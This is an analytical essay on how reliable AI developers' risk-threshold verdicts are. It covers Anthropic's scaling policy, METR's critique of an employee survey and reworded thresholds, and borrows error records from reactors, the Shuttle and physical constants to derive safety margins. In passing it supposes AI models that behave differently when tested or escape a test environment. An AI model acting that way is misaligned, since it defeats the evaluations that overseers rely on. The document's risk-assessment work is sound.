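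Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the probability was 1% had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Even a unanimous result could not have shown that the probability was "very low".

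Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

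Anthropic followed up only with employees whose survey answers implied more risk, which could bias the result downwards. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations. The survey's wording could also have biased the result downwards. Anthropic told employees in the survey that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

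METR also questioned whether the verdict followed from the survey, because a model that can't fully automate research may still greatly accelerate it. For example, models could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. METR also noted that Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing for this.

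Anthropic cooperated with METR's review, giving it unpublished evidence that included examples of the model's mistakes. Anthropic requested no redactions, although the agreement allowed it to veto publication. METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the missing answer, so it dropped two objections from an updated version of the review. METR kept its main objections to the survey and the reasoning.

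In August, Anthropic rated this risk "low", with less confidence than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. The February report rated the risk "very low" in its summary table but "low for the time being" in the text that METR quotes. The August rating is higher than the one in the table but matches the one in the text, so ai.rud.is describes it as unchanged.

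Anthropic had also added a more measurable test, CoBench. It uses real technical problems that the company's staff have already solved, and measures how often a model finds the underlying cause. The strongest internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. In log-odds, the distance is

1.73 − 0.52 = 1.21.

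A better scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified by the same amount, so weak elicitation alone has produced errors as large as the gap the verdict partly depends on. This doesn't show that better tools would take Model 2 to 85%, because the tests differ.

Anthropic also estimated in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR later found that in October, capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before. Both findings could be right, because the August estimate covered the period to 15 July and METR's range was wide. If they are, the August estimate was out of date within about three months.

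### Reworded thresholds

A verdict of "not crossed" depends on the threshold as well as the model. If a company rewords the threshold, the verdict can stay the same even when a model would cross the threshold as originally written.

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to develop them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise they require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the AI would have to enable a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs to design and deploy a weapon that would require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists if the team had nothing better than the AI models of 2023.

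In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups uplift in making such weapons. In August, it wrote that its models may give the relevant groups significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

| | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Not crossed | No published answer |
| August 2026 | Possibly crossed | Not crossed |

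Anthropic's answer to the original question changed from "no" to "perhaps", but its official verdict was "not crossed" both times, so readers who compare only the verdicts may conclude that little has changed. Anthropic could have kept the verdicts comparable by assessing both generations of models under both wordings of the question.

Anthropic changed the wording to better track the threat it is concerned about. The new wording is also more precise, since it specifies the team, the task and the comparison. The old phrase, "significantly help", is so vague that two careful assessors could disagree about almost any capable model.

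Zvi accepts the new wording as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it covers only one route to a weapon. For example, a model could make an existing team of specialists much faster without replacing any of them.

The broader objection is that a commitment constrains a company much less if the company can reword the threshold as a model approaches it. Zvi agrees that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones, but thinks they should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when a model is about to cross the threshold. Still, Zvi thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about which models to release, and expects them to restrict an obviously dangerous model even if it technically falls below a threshold.

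The threshold for automated research has also risen. The February survey asked about replacing one entry-level researcher, whereas the threshold in the July 2026 policy is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model could therefore pass the February test and still fall far short of the new one. Zvi reads the August report as showing that many engineers at Anthropic now think models could replace junior staff within months. The answer to the February question may therefore soon be "yes".

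The second criterion in the July policy is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic has clarified this criterion twice. In April it specified that the criterion refers to the speed of progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling researchers' output need not double the rate of progress. In July it added that overall progress must accelerate. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its earlier speed without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the earlier speed, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the threshold is not crossed. Anthropic's reason is that it intends the threshold to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, which a constant rate of progress doesn't indicate. It acknowledges that this has been hard to define.

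A developer may also reword a threshold because it had overestimated the danger. In 2023, Anthropic set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and operate independently. In October 2024 it reduced this to a "checkpoint" that prompts further tests, because it no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first chosen, called for ASL-3 protections. This judgement that the original threshold was too cautious appears in a log of policy changes, so anyone who collects only verdicts on models would miss it.

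Developers can also redefine the safeguard standards behind their verdicts. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risks in question. Anyone assessing whether Anthropic met its security standard therefore has to check which version applied.

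Some verdicts depend on earlier ones. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. If Anthropic had underestimated the danger of that older model, it could have repeated the error for the new one, so the two verdicts should not count as independent successes.

### What follows from a verdict

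The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, its policy has listed its own plans separately from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in the company's new roadmap are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on it.

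A company has a reason to decide that a model has not crossed a risk threshold if crossing it would force the company to take expensive measures. Weaker obligations reduce that temptation, but they also mean that an accurate verdict offers less protection.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so if it underestimates a model's capabilities, the policy might not require the review most likely to catch the error. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, has been able to request a review even when the policy doesn't require one, but it had not done so for the August report when the report came out.

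## What other fields found when they checked their risk estimates

No AI model has caused a catastrophe so far, so nobody can compare developers' verdicts with one. Forecasts and tests have produced a few dozen measurable errors at most. These give an idea of the typical error, but we can learn little from them about how often an estimate is wrong by a factor of 100. If that happened once in 200 estimates, a sample of 30 would probably not include a case. Nuclear engineers, space agencies and physicists have kept records for much longer.

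The best-known cases from other fields are a biased sample, because people remember Three Mile Island and Challenger for what went wrong. The measurements of physical constants are more representative, because the researchers who checked them counted both good and bad estimates.

### Reactor accidents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the risk from US nuclear power plants, and about 60 people worked on it for three years. No reactor of the type it studied had melted its fuel in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). By the rule of three, that record alone could rule out only a risk above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The team therefore broke possible accidents down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, which it had data on, and combined their probabilities. It concluded that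 a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years.

Roughly 100 US reactors have been running in an average year since then, which comes to about 5,000 reactor-years. The estimate implies

5,000 / 20,000 = 0.25

core melts over that period, and there has been one, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one was 22%. But a single accident is also compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from a tenth of the estimate to 22 times as high.

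The apparent error also depends on the date of the check. Just after Three Mile Island, US reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years since the study, so the estimate would have looked 100 times too low. After half a century of operation, it looks four times too low.

Five large power reactors have melted down worldwide in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the estimated rate. However, the study covered only US plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. The three Fukushima meltdowns also had a common cause, a tsunami that knocked out the reactors' backup power. Counting them as one accident makes the rate three times the estimate. The estimate was probably too low, but the team had stated an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, so the actual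 rate is not clearly outside that range.

Critics objected mainly to how confidently the team presented its results. A history on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website agrees that the summary stated the very low probabilities more confidently than the limited data justified. In 1978, an outside review found that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainties, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG).

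The team also erred in the other direction by assuming that the containment building around a melted core would eventually fail and release radioactivity, but the building at Three Mile Island held.

The operating record is too short to test estimates for the very worst accidents. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission used a poll of experts to put the chance of an accident that could kill 3,400 people at around 1 in a million per reactor-year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The 1975 team put its own worst case, with 3,300 early deaths, at about 1 in a billion. These estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, but over 20,000 reactor-years they imply 0.02 and 0.00002 such accidents, so we would expect to see none under either estimate.

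### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it at roughly 1 in 100. He pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

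According to *NASA Works to Lower Shuttle, ISS Flight Risk*, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights by 2004. It lost no more before the programme ended after 135 flights. The table compares three estimates with that record. The third is the failure rate of earlier rockets, which a range safety officer calculated from 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Signed error (log-odds) |
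|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | +7.3 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| Earlier rockets | 1 in 24 | 5.6 | −1.1 |

The managers' error is nearly four times as large in log-odds as the error on the MATH test in the 2021 AI contest. If their estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. They dismissed the record of earlier rockets because those rockets carried no crew, and argued that a crewed vehicle's chance of success must be close to 1. The earlier rockets' failure rate would have been a much more accurate estimate, even though it overstated the risk.

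The engineers' estimate seems nearly right partly because the risk fell over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at earlier points in the programme. The risk barely changed over the first 25 flights. It then fell in steps, mainly after engineers learned what to fix from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and ended up almost ten times lower. collectSPACE gives the early figures as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If those figures are right, the engineers' estimate was about ten times too low for the flights they were working on.

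A recalculation in hindsight could exaggerate the early risk, since the analysts knew which parts had failed. With these figures, the chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss was only

(8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁵ ≈ 7%.

But the rule of three supports a similar warning without hindsight. After 24 successful flights, the record was still compatible with a risk of about 1 in 8 per flight.

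NASA had treated those successes as stronger evidence than they were. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the seal's radius, and tests suggested that a seal would fail only if the erosion went three times as deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor left, because its builders evidently don't understand the load or the material. By the same reasoning, if an AI model escapes a test environment and does little damage, its developer can't count the damage avoided as part of a safety margin.

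### An estimate that was too pessimistic

NASA had earlier made a large error in the opposite direction. An analysis in the 1960s reportedly gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of landing people on the Moon and returning them safely. Six of the seven crews that set out to land did so, and all seven came home. Taking 5% as the estimate for each mission, the signed error is

log-odds(1/7) − log-odds(0.95) = −1.79 − 2.94 = −4.7.

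The comparison is a little unfair to the analysts, because engineers kept testing and improving the spacecraft after the estimate.

The false alarm may have contributed to the later complacency. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) describe the pessimistic results of NASA's early risk analysis and note that the agency used such methods much more after Challenger. By then its managers had spent years relying on engineering judgement instead of calculated probabilities. An exaggerated estimate can therefore waste money and may also lead people to ignore the next one.

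### Physical constants

Physicists publish measurements with an uncertainty, usually a standard deviation, and later measure the same quantities more precisely, so thousands of stated uncertainties can be checked. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) checked those for quantities such as the speed of light and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors.

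According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside a 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share outside the interval ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

Some of these errors came from a single wrong assumption. Henrion and Fischhoff recount that Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Repeating the experiment with the same figure would have made the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

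In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) made a much larger check, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and counted how often they differed by more than their combined uncertainty allowed. If errors followed the normal distribution (the bell curve), differences of more than five standard deviations would almost never occur.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 standard deviations | Differ by more than 5 |
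|---|---|---|
| Expected from the normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical studies | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

A distribution has "fat tails" when extreme errors are much more common than under the bell curve. For the fundamental constants, differences of more than two standard deviations were about five times as common as expected, while differences of more than five were over 100,000 times as common. Someone who looked only at moderate errors would conclude that physicists were somewhat overconfident, and would miss how much they had underestimated the chance of extreme errors.

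### Shlyakhter's correction

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposed using such records to correct new estimates. He first expressed each past error in units of the uncertainty that the experts had stated:

x = (true value − estimate) / stated standard deviation

He used a later, more precise value in place of the true one. In three sets of physics data, between 15% and 30% of errors were larger than two standard deviations, and about 5% were larger than four.

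His explanation is that experts misjudge the standard deviation. Suppose the real standard deviation is t times the stated one, and t varies from case to case. If t is 1, the experts were right and large errors are rare. If t is 3, an error of six stated standard deviations is two real standard deviations, which is not unusual. Mixing many cases with different values of t produces a distribution with a narrow centre and fat tails.

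Shlyakhter described the variation in t with a single number, u. If u is 0, the stated uncertainties are right and errors follow the bell curve. The larger u is, the more the experts have understated their uncertainty. When u is at least 1 and x at least 3, the share of errors larger than x, in either direction, is approximately

S(x) = e^(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

To apply this, an analyst can collect old estimates with their stated uncertainties and outcomes, and calculate x for each. The analyst then finds the value of u that best fits how often errors of each size occurred, and widens the range around the new estimate accordingly. Shlyakhter found that u was about 1 for physical measurements and about 3 for forecasts of population and energy use.

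Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency forecasts a country will use 100 units of energy in ten years' time, with a standard deviation of 10.

| | 95% range | Chance of being off by more than 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 80 to 120 | 0.00006% |
| u = 1 (physical measurements) | 61 to 139 | 2% |
| u = 3 (population and energy forecasts) | 19 to 181 | 16% |

The correction roughly doubles the width of the 95% range when u is 1 and quadruples it when u is 3. It matters most for improbable outcomes. A power company that has to prepare for demand above 150 units would ignore the possibility if it relied on the bell curve, but with u at 3 the chance is about 8%, half of the 16%.

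Even this correction may be too small. Shlyakhter left out the most extreme errors, reasoning that they were probably blunders or had some special cause. His *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994) shows that he excluded about a quarter of the energy projections for this reason. A developer can't know in advance that its own estimate is free of blunders, so it has reason to include such cases. Bailey did include them, and found more extreme errors than Shlyakhter's formula predicts. With u at 1, the formula predicts that 0.05% of errors exceed ten standard deviations, but 2.9% of Bailey's comparisons of fundamental constants differed by that much.

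The energy projections were too high about as often as they were too low, so widening the range was enough. If a field tends to err in one direction, as forecasters of AI capabilities mostly have, an analyst also has to move the centre of the range.

### How far this applies to AI

The tendency to state too narrow a range is likely to carry over to AI. It appears in fields with little in common, and Shlyakhter suspected that it comes from the way people think. Practice doesn't reliably correct it. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime became more accurate, but physicists narrowed their stated uncertainties just as fast, so large surprises remained as common. Energy forecasts for 1990 made in 1987 were no less overconfident than those made in 1983.

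The short record of AI forecasts is mixed. The 80% ranges in AI Digest's survey contained the outcome 81% of the time, so those forecasters were not overconfident on average. But METR's seven-month trend missed the November 2026 time horizon by four to five standard deviations, based on its published interval. Under the bell curve, an error of that size would happen about once in 100,000 forecasts. It would happen about 3% of the time with u at 1, and 19% with u at 3. Like many stated uncertainties, the interval covered only the sources of error that someone could calculate.

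The size of the correction is much harder to transfer. Shlyakhter warned that analysts usually have only partly relevant records and must choose the most similar one. He therefore wanted them to report the original range first and the correction separately, so that others could undo it. Bailey's results show how much the correction depends on which record is chosen. When six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, extreme disagreements were far rarer than in most of his data, but they were common in the same laboratories' chemical analyses.

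Reactors and Shuttles also differ from AI models in ways that affect the comparison. The Shuttle flew for 30 years, which gave engineers time to find its faults, whereas developers replace AI models every few months. The reactor team warned readers in 1975 not to apply its risk estimate to the reactors of 2000, because it expected newer designs to be safer. An old estimate for an AI model, by contrast, is more likely to be too low for its successor. Unlike pumps and valves, AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested, and people search for prompts that make them fail.

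AI developers can run the same model through a simulated attack thousands of times, whereas reactor engineers can't cause meltdowns to measure how often they happen. These repeated tests can make estimates of capability much more precise than any estimate in the reactor study, but they do little to improve the other parts of a risk estimate.

For these reasons, a developer shouldn't take the average error or the typical spread from reactors or physics when it has data on errors in AI risk estimates. But it can reasonably borrow the shape of the error distribution's tail, because AI's record is too short to estimate it from.

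## How to calculate a safety margin from past errors

The Code gives no formula for the safety margin, but a developer can calculate one in at least four ways. It can add the largest past error to its new estimate, allow for growth in capability until the next check, include the chance that its whole argument is flawed, or start with a wide margin and narrow it as people use the model without incident. These methods deal with different kinds of error, so one model may need several of them.

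### Adding the largest past error

This method needs a list of past signed errors and the assumption that they are exchangeable with the next one, meaning that their order carries no information. With n past errors, each of the n + 1 errors, including the next, is then equally likely to be the largest (ignoring ties). The next error is therefore larger than all the earlier ones with a probability of

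1 / (n + 1).

If a developer uses the largest of 19 past errors as its safety margin, the margin will be big enough 95% of the time. For 99%, it needs 99 past errors. This holds for any distribution of errors, including one with fat tails. But it doesn't show how far the next error could exceed the margin, and with fat tails that could be very far.

AI Digest's 2025 survey provides four errors in log-odds: −0.55, +0.03, +0.57 and +1.03. Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will score 60% on a hacking test, which is 0.41 in log-odds. Adding the largest error, 1.03, gives 1.44, or about 81%. If the risk tier starts at 80%, the developer should prepare the safeguards now, although its best estimate is 20 points below the tier. The same applies to any forecast above 59%.

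Four errors give a cover of 4/5, or 80%. Including the two errors from the 2021 contest raises the cover to 6/7, or 86%. It also raises the score to plan for from 81% to 91%, because one of the added errors is the +1.94 on MATH, and with so few cases one large error mostly determines the margin.

The coverage is also an average over all the sets of errors a developer might have collected, so a developer whose past errors happened to be small will have a margin that is too small. If the errors are independent draws from one distribution, a margin equal to the largest of 19 past errors has a 14% chance of covering less than 90% of future errors.

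Related errors are a bigger problem. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are quite closely correlated with scores on the survey's other three tests, perhaps because all five depend on the same underlying ability. In a year of unexpectedly fast progress, forecasts for all five will tend to be too low. The four errors from 2025 are then more like each other than like an error from 2027, which breaks the assumption. It would be more cautious to treat each forecasting round as a single case and record its worst error. Only two rounds have percentage errors, so the cover falls to 2/3.

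### Allowing for growth until the next check

If a capability doubles every d months, then in t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.17, over the six months that the Code normally allows between updates of a Model Report. If a risk tier starts at a time horizon of 40 hours, a developer that checks every six months should therefore act once it measures 40 / 3.17, or about 12.6 hours. Time horizons would grow from METR's highest figure of 27 hours to 40 hours in only about two months.

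The margin needs to cover the time until the developer notices a problem, which may be later than the next scheduled check. Anthropic's biology filters were off on its feedback platforms for about 11 months. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about eightfold in that time, so a margin of 3.2 would have been much too small for the models that contractors were using by the end.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With the older estimate of seven months, growth over six months is only 1.8-fold. This uncertainty matters less when checks are more frequent, since over two months the two doubling times give factors of 1.5 and 1.2. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* provides for lighter tests between full assessments. Companies can schedule these by date, training compute or number of users, for example. Scheduling by compute makes sense for a model in training, which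 can improve a lot in a few weeks.

METR's trend covers successive models, so it overstates how fast a single unchanged model becomes more capable. Better scaffolds and larger token budgets can still make such a model more useful to an attacker, but there is no reason to expect them to double its time horizon every 3.6 months. The full rate is appropriate when a developer keeps replacing the model behind a product or reuses an old assessment for a new model.

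Task length also doesn't measure danger. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and each doubling of a model's time horizon adds 1 (an invented figure) to its log-odds of completing the attack.

| Time horizon | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5% |
| 10 hours | 12% |
| 20 hours | 27% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 73% |
| 320 hours | 95% |

An eightfold increase in the length of software tasks a model can complete makes success about ten times as likely when the increase is from 5 to 40 hours, but less than twice as likely when it is from 40 to 320 hours. The connection is even weaker in biology, because a model that can complete longer software tasks doesn't give a novice practical skills or a laboratory. A developer can use the growth factor to judge how much a capability may have improved, but must estimate the resulting harm separately.

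### Including the chance of a flawed argument

A developer can calculate a risk correctly and still be wrong because one of its assumptions is false, as Anthropic was about its filters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include this possibility. If X is a catastrophe and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

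A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

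Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, apply similar reasoning to software for safety-critical systems such as nuclear reactors. They consider an expert who claims that the probability of failure is at most y, but accepts a chance x that the claim is wrong. If the expert can't say how high the probability would then be, the most cautious assumption is that failure is certain. The total risk can be as high as

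(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

If a developer claims that the probability of harm is at most 0.1%, and there is a 5% chance that the claim is wrong, the overall probability of harm can be as high as 5.1%. Reducing the claimed risk to 0.01% with better filters would hardly change this. Reducing the chance that the claim is wrong from 5% to 1% would lower the maximum to 1.1%.

Certain harm is usually too pessimistic an assumption. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, replace it with an upper limit h on the probability of harm if the claim is wrong:

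(1 − x) × y + x × h.

If h is 2%, the total in the same example is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. This limit on h changes the total 25-fold, so the developer needs evidence for the limit.

*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) suggests using "backup claims", which hold even if the main claim fails. Suppose 90% of new airliner models have an accident in at most one in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in every 100. Someone who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If the manufacturer could show that even the less safe models have an accident in at most one in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000.

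An AI developer might make the main claim that its filters block help with biological weapons, and the backup claim that most novices would fail in the laboratory even without the filters. The Active Site trial supports the backup claim for 2025 models, since its participants used models without filters. Its support for the same claim about newer models is much weaker.

#### Estimating the chance of a flaw

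Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Long arguments have more places to go wrong, and one safety analysis of a particle collider had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

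That collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case, which relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. If they had, nobody would be here to observe it. The researchers corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is another reason not to assume that a flaw makes harm certain.

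AI developers' arguments are probably less reliable than these. Anthropic has corrected one of the four risk ratings in its February 2026 report. Four ratings from one company are far too few to establish an error rate, but they make a 0.1% chance of error hard to defend. Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly, because the formula uses these two numbers.

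#### Objections to the method

Ord and colleagues accept that when a risk estimate is moderate, uncertainty about the argument behind it could just as well mean that the risk is lower than estimated. But if an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises it. For the same reason, doubt lowers a very high estimate.

Another objection is that no argument is infallible, so the method would forbid everything. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two arguments each put the risk at no more than 0.1%, and have independent 5% and 10% chances of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.5%. The worst-case total risk is then about 0.6%, compared with 5.1% for the first argument alone. Most of this improvement disappears if the arguments share a weak premise, such as when both rely on a model's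 written reasoning.

Without supporting evidence, rounding up a risk estimate gives less protection than it seems to. When the UK licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts couldn't agree that its protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues recall that some people seemed to reason that, since they were fairly confident of this figure, they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain. Under the worst-case formula, that claim would have required 99.91% confidence in the original figure. Later tests supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence, but the experts didn't have those results when they made the claim.

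Anthropic did something similar when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" to allow for flaws in its reasoning. If "very low" meant 0.1% and "low" meant 1%, the increase would cover up to a 0.9% chance of a flaw that made a catastrophe certain, or about a 9% chance of a flaw that made one 10% likely. Without definitions of the labels, readers can't tell how much doubt the margin covers.

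### Learning from safe operation

A period without incidents is evidence that a safety claim is correct, and Bayes' theorem shows how much it should count. Suppose a developer has confidence p that the chance of a serious incident is at most y per release. If the claim is wrong, the chance is some higher value q. After n releases without an incident, the estimated risk of the next release is approximately

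[p × y + (1 − p) × q(1 − q)ⁿ] / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ]

when y is very small. A cautious developer uses the q that makes the result largest. A very high q would probably have caused an incident already, and a very low q adds little risk, so the worst value is in between, usually near 1/n.

The table applies this to a developer that is 80% confident of a limit of 1 in 100,000.

| Releases without an incident | Worst-case risk of the next release |
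|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 30 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |

The last row matches an example by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini. Even after 1,000 uneventful releases, the worst-case risk is about ten times the claimed limit. The figure for 30 releases is much lower than the 10% from the rule of three, partly because the developer started with 80% confidence and partly because the figure is an expected risk rather than a 95% upper limit. With 50% initial confidence, the figure for 30 releases would be 0.9%.

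No company releases 1,000 models. A developer could count conversations instead and collect thousands within minutes, but its claim would then be about the risk per conversation, which has to be far smaller than the risk per model. The conversations would also need to resemble future ones, since a million homework questions are no evidence of how a model responds to someone planning an attack.

The method also needs a reliable record of incidents, which a simple count may not provide. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a vehicle's safety software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that even attempts to use such records cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A count of an AI filter's errors has the same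 defect if it combines blocked homework questions with answered requests about weapons.

#### Growing use

Past safe operation supports confidence in a similar amount of future use, which takes less time if use is growing. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) considers a developer that is initially 90% sure its self-driving vehicle has no dangerous design faults. After some period of safe operation, the developer can be about 94% confident that five times as much further operation will be free of accidents. If the fleet size is constant, one safe year supports that confidence for the next five years. But if the fleet grows steadily from zero, it completes five times the first year's driving in only about the next 1.45 years.

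Use of an AI model can grow faster than that. If it doubles every three months, the model's use over the next eight months will be more than five times all its past use, however long it has been available. A developer that gives more people access after each month without an incident therefore has to keep collecting new evidence.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini think that substantial confidence that a system has no faults is plausible only if the system is very simple, such as a monitor that brakes when an obstacle is close. A large AI model is far from simple. Their method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single accident erases all the confidence built up before it.

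#### When the system changes

When a developer replaces a model, it needs to know how much of the old model's safe record counts for the new one. Other industries have faced the same question when updating their systems. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) notes that arguments such as "proven-in-use" and "globally-at-least-equivalent" often come up when organisations certify or license critical systems.

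*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much earlier evidence of safety reduces the road testing a self-driving car needs. The target is 95% confidence that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the US, who cause about one per 92 million miles. A developer that is 90% confident before road tests that its car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to reach the target, while one that is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

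Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles and the developer replaces it with version B. How many miles B needs depends on how sure the developer is that B is no worse than A.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B needs without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of just 1% adds 19 million miles to the road testing required. At 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did, even though the developer also has A's record. This is because the developer had strong evidence for A's safety before the road tests, while its only evidence for B before testing is the comparison with A. If the developer can also make a strong case for B directly, it should use it.

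A very long safe record for car A can even make car B harder to approve, which Zhao and colleagues call the "too good to be true" effect. The record makes it more likely that A is almost perfect, and B must be no worse than A. Under their cautious assumptions, the small initial chance that A is excellent and B is not then matters more.

These results are discouraging for AI, because a new model is usually more capable than the old one and may therefore be more dangerous. In this example, the method gives no confidence in B if the developer is at most 10% confident that B is no worse than A. The European Commission's text of the Code normally requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to a model after release, but it exempts models that count as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. A company that is too confident in that comparison could therefore lose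 some of the evidence that would reveal its mistake.

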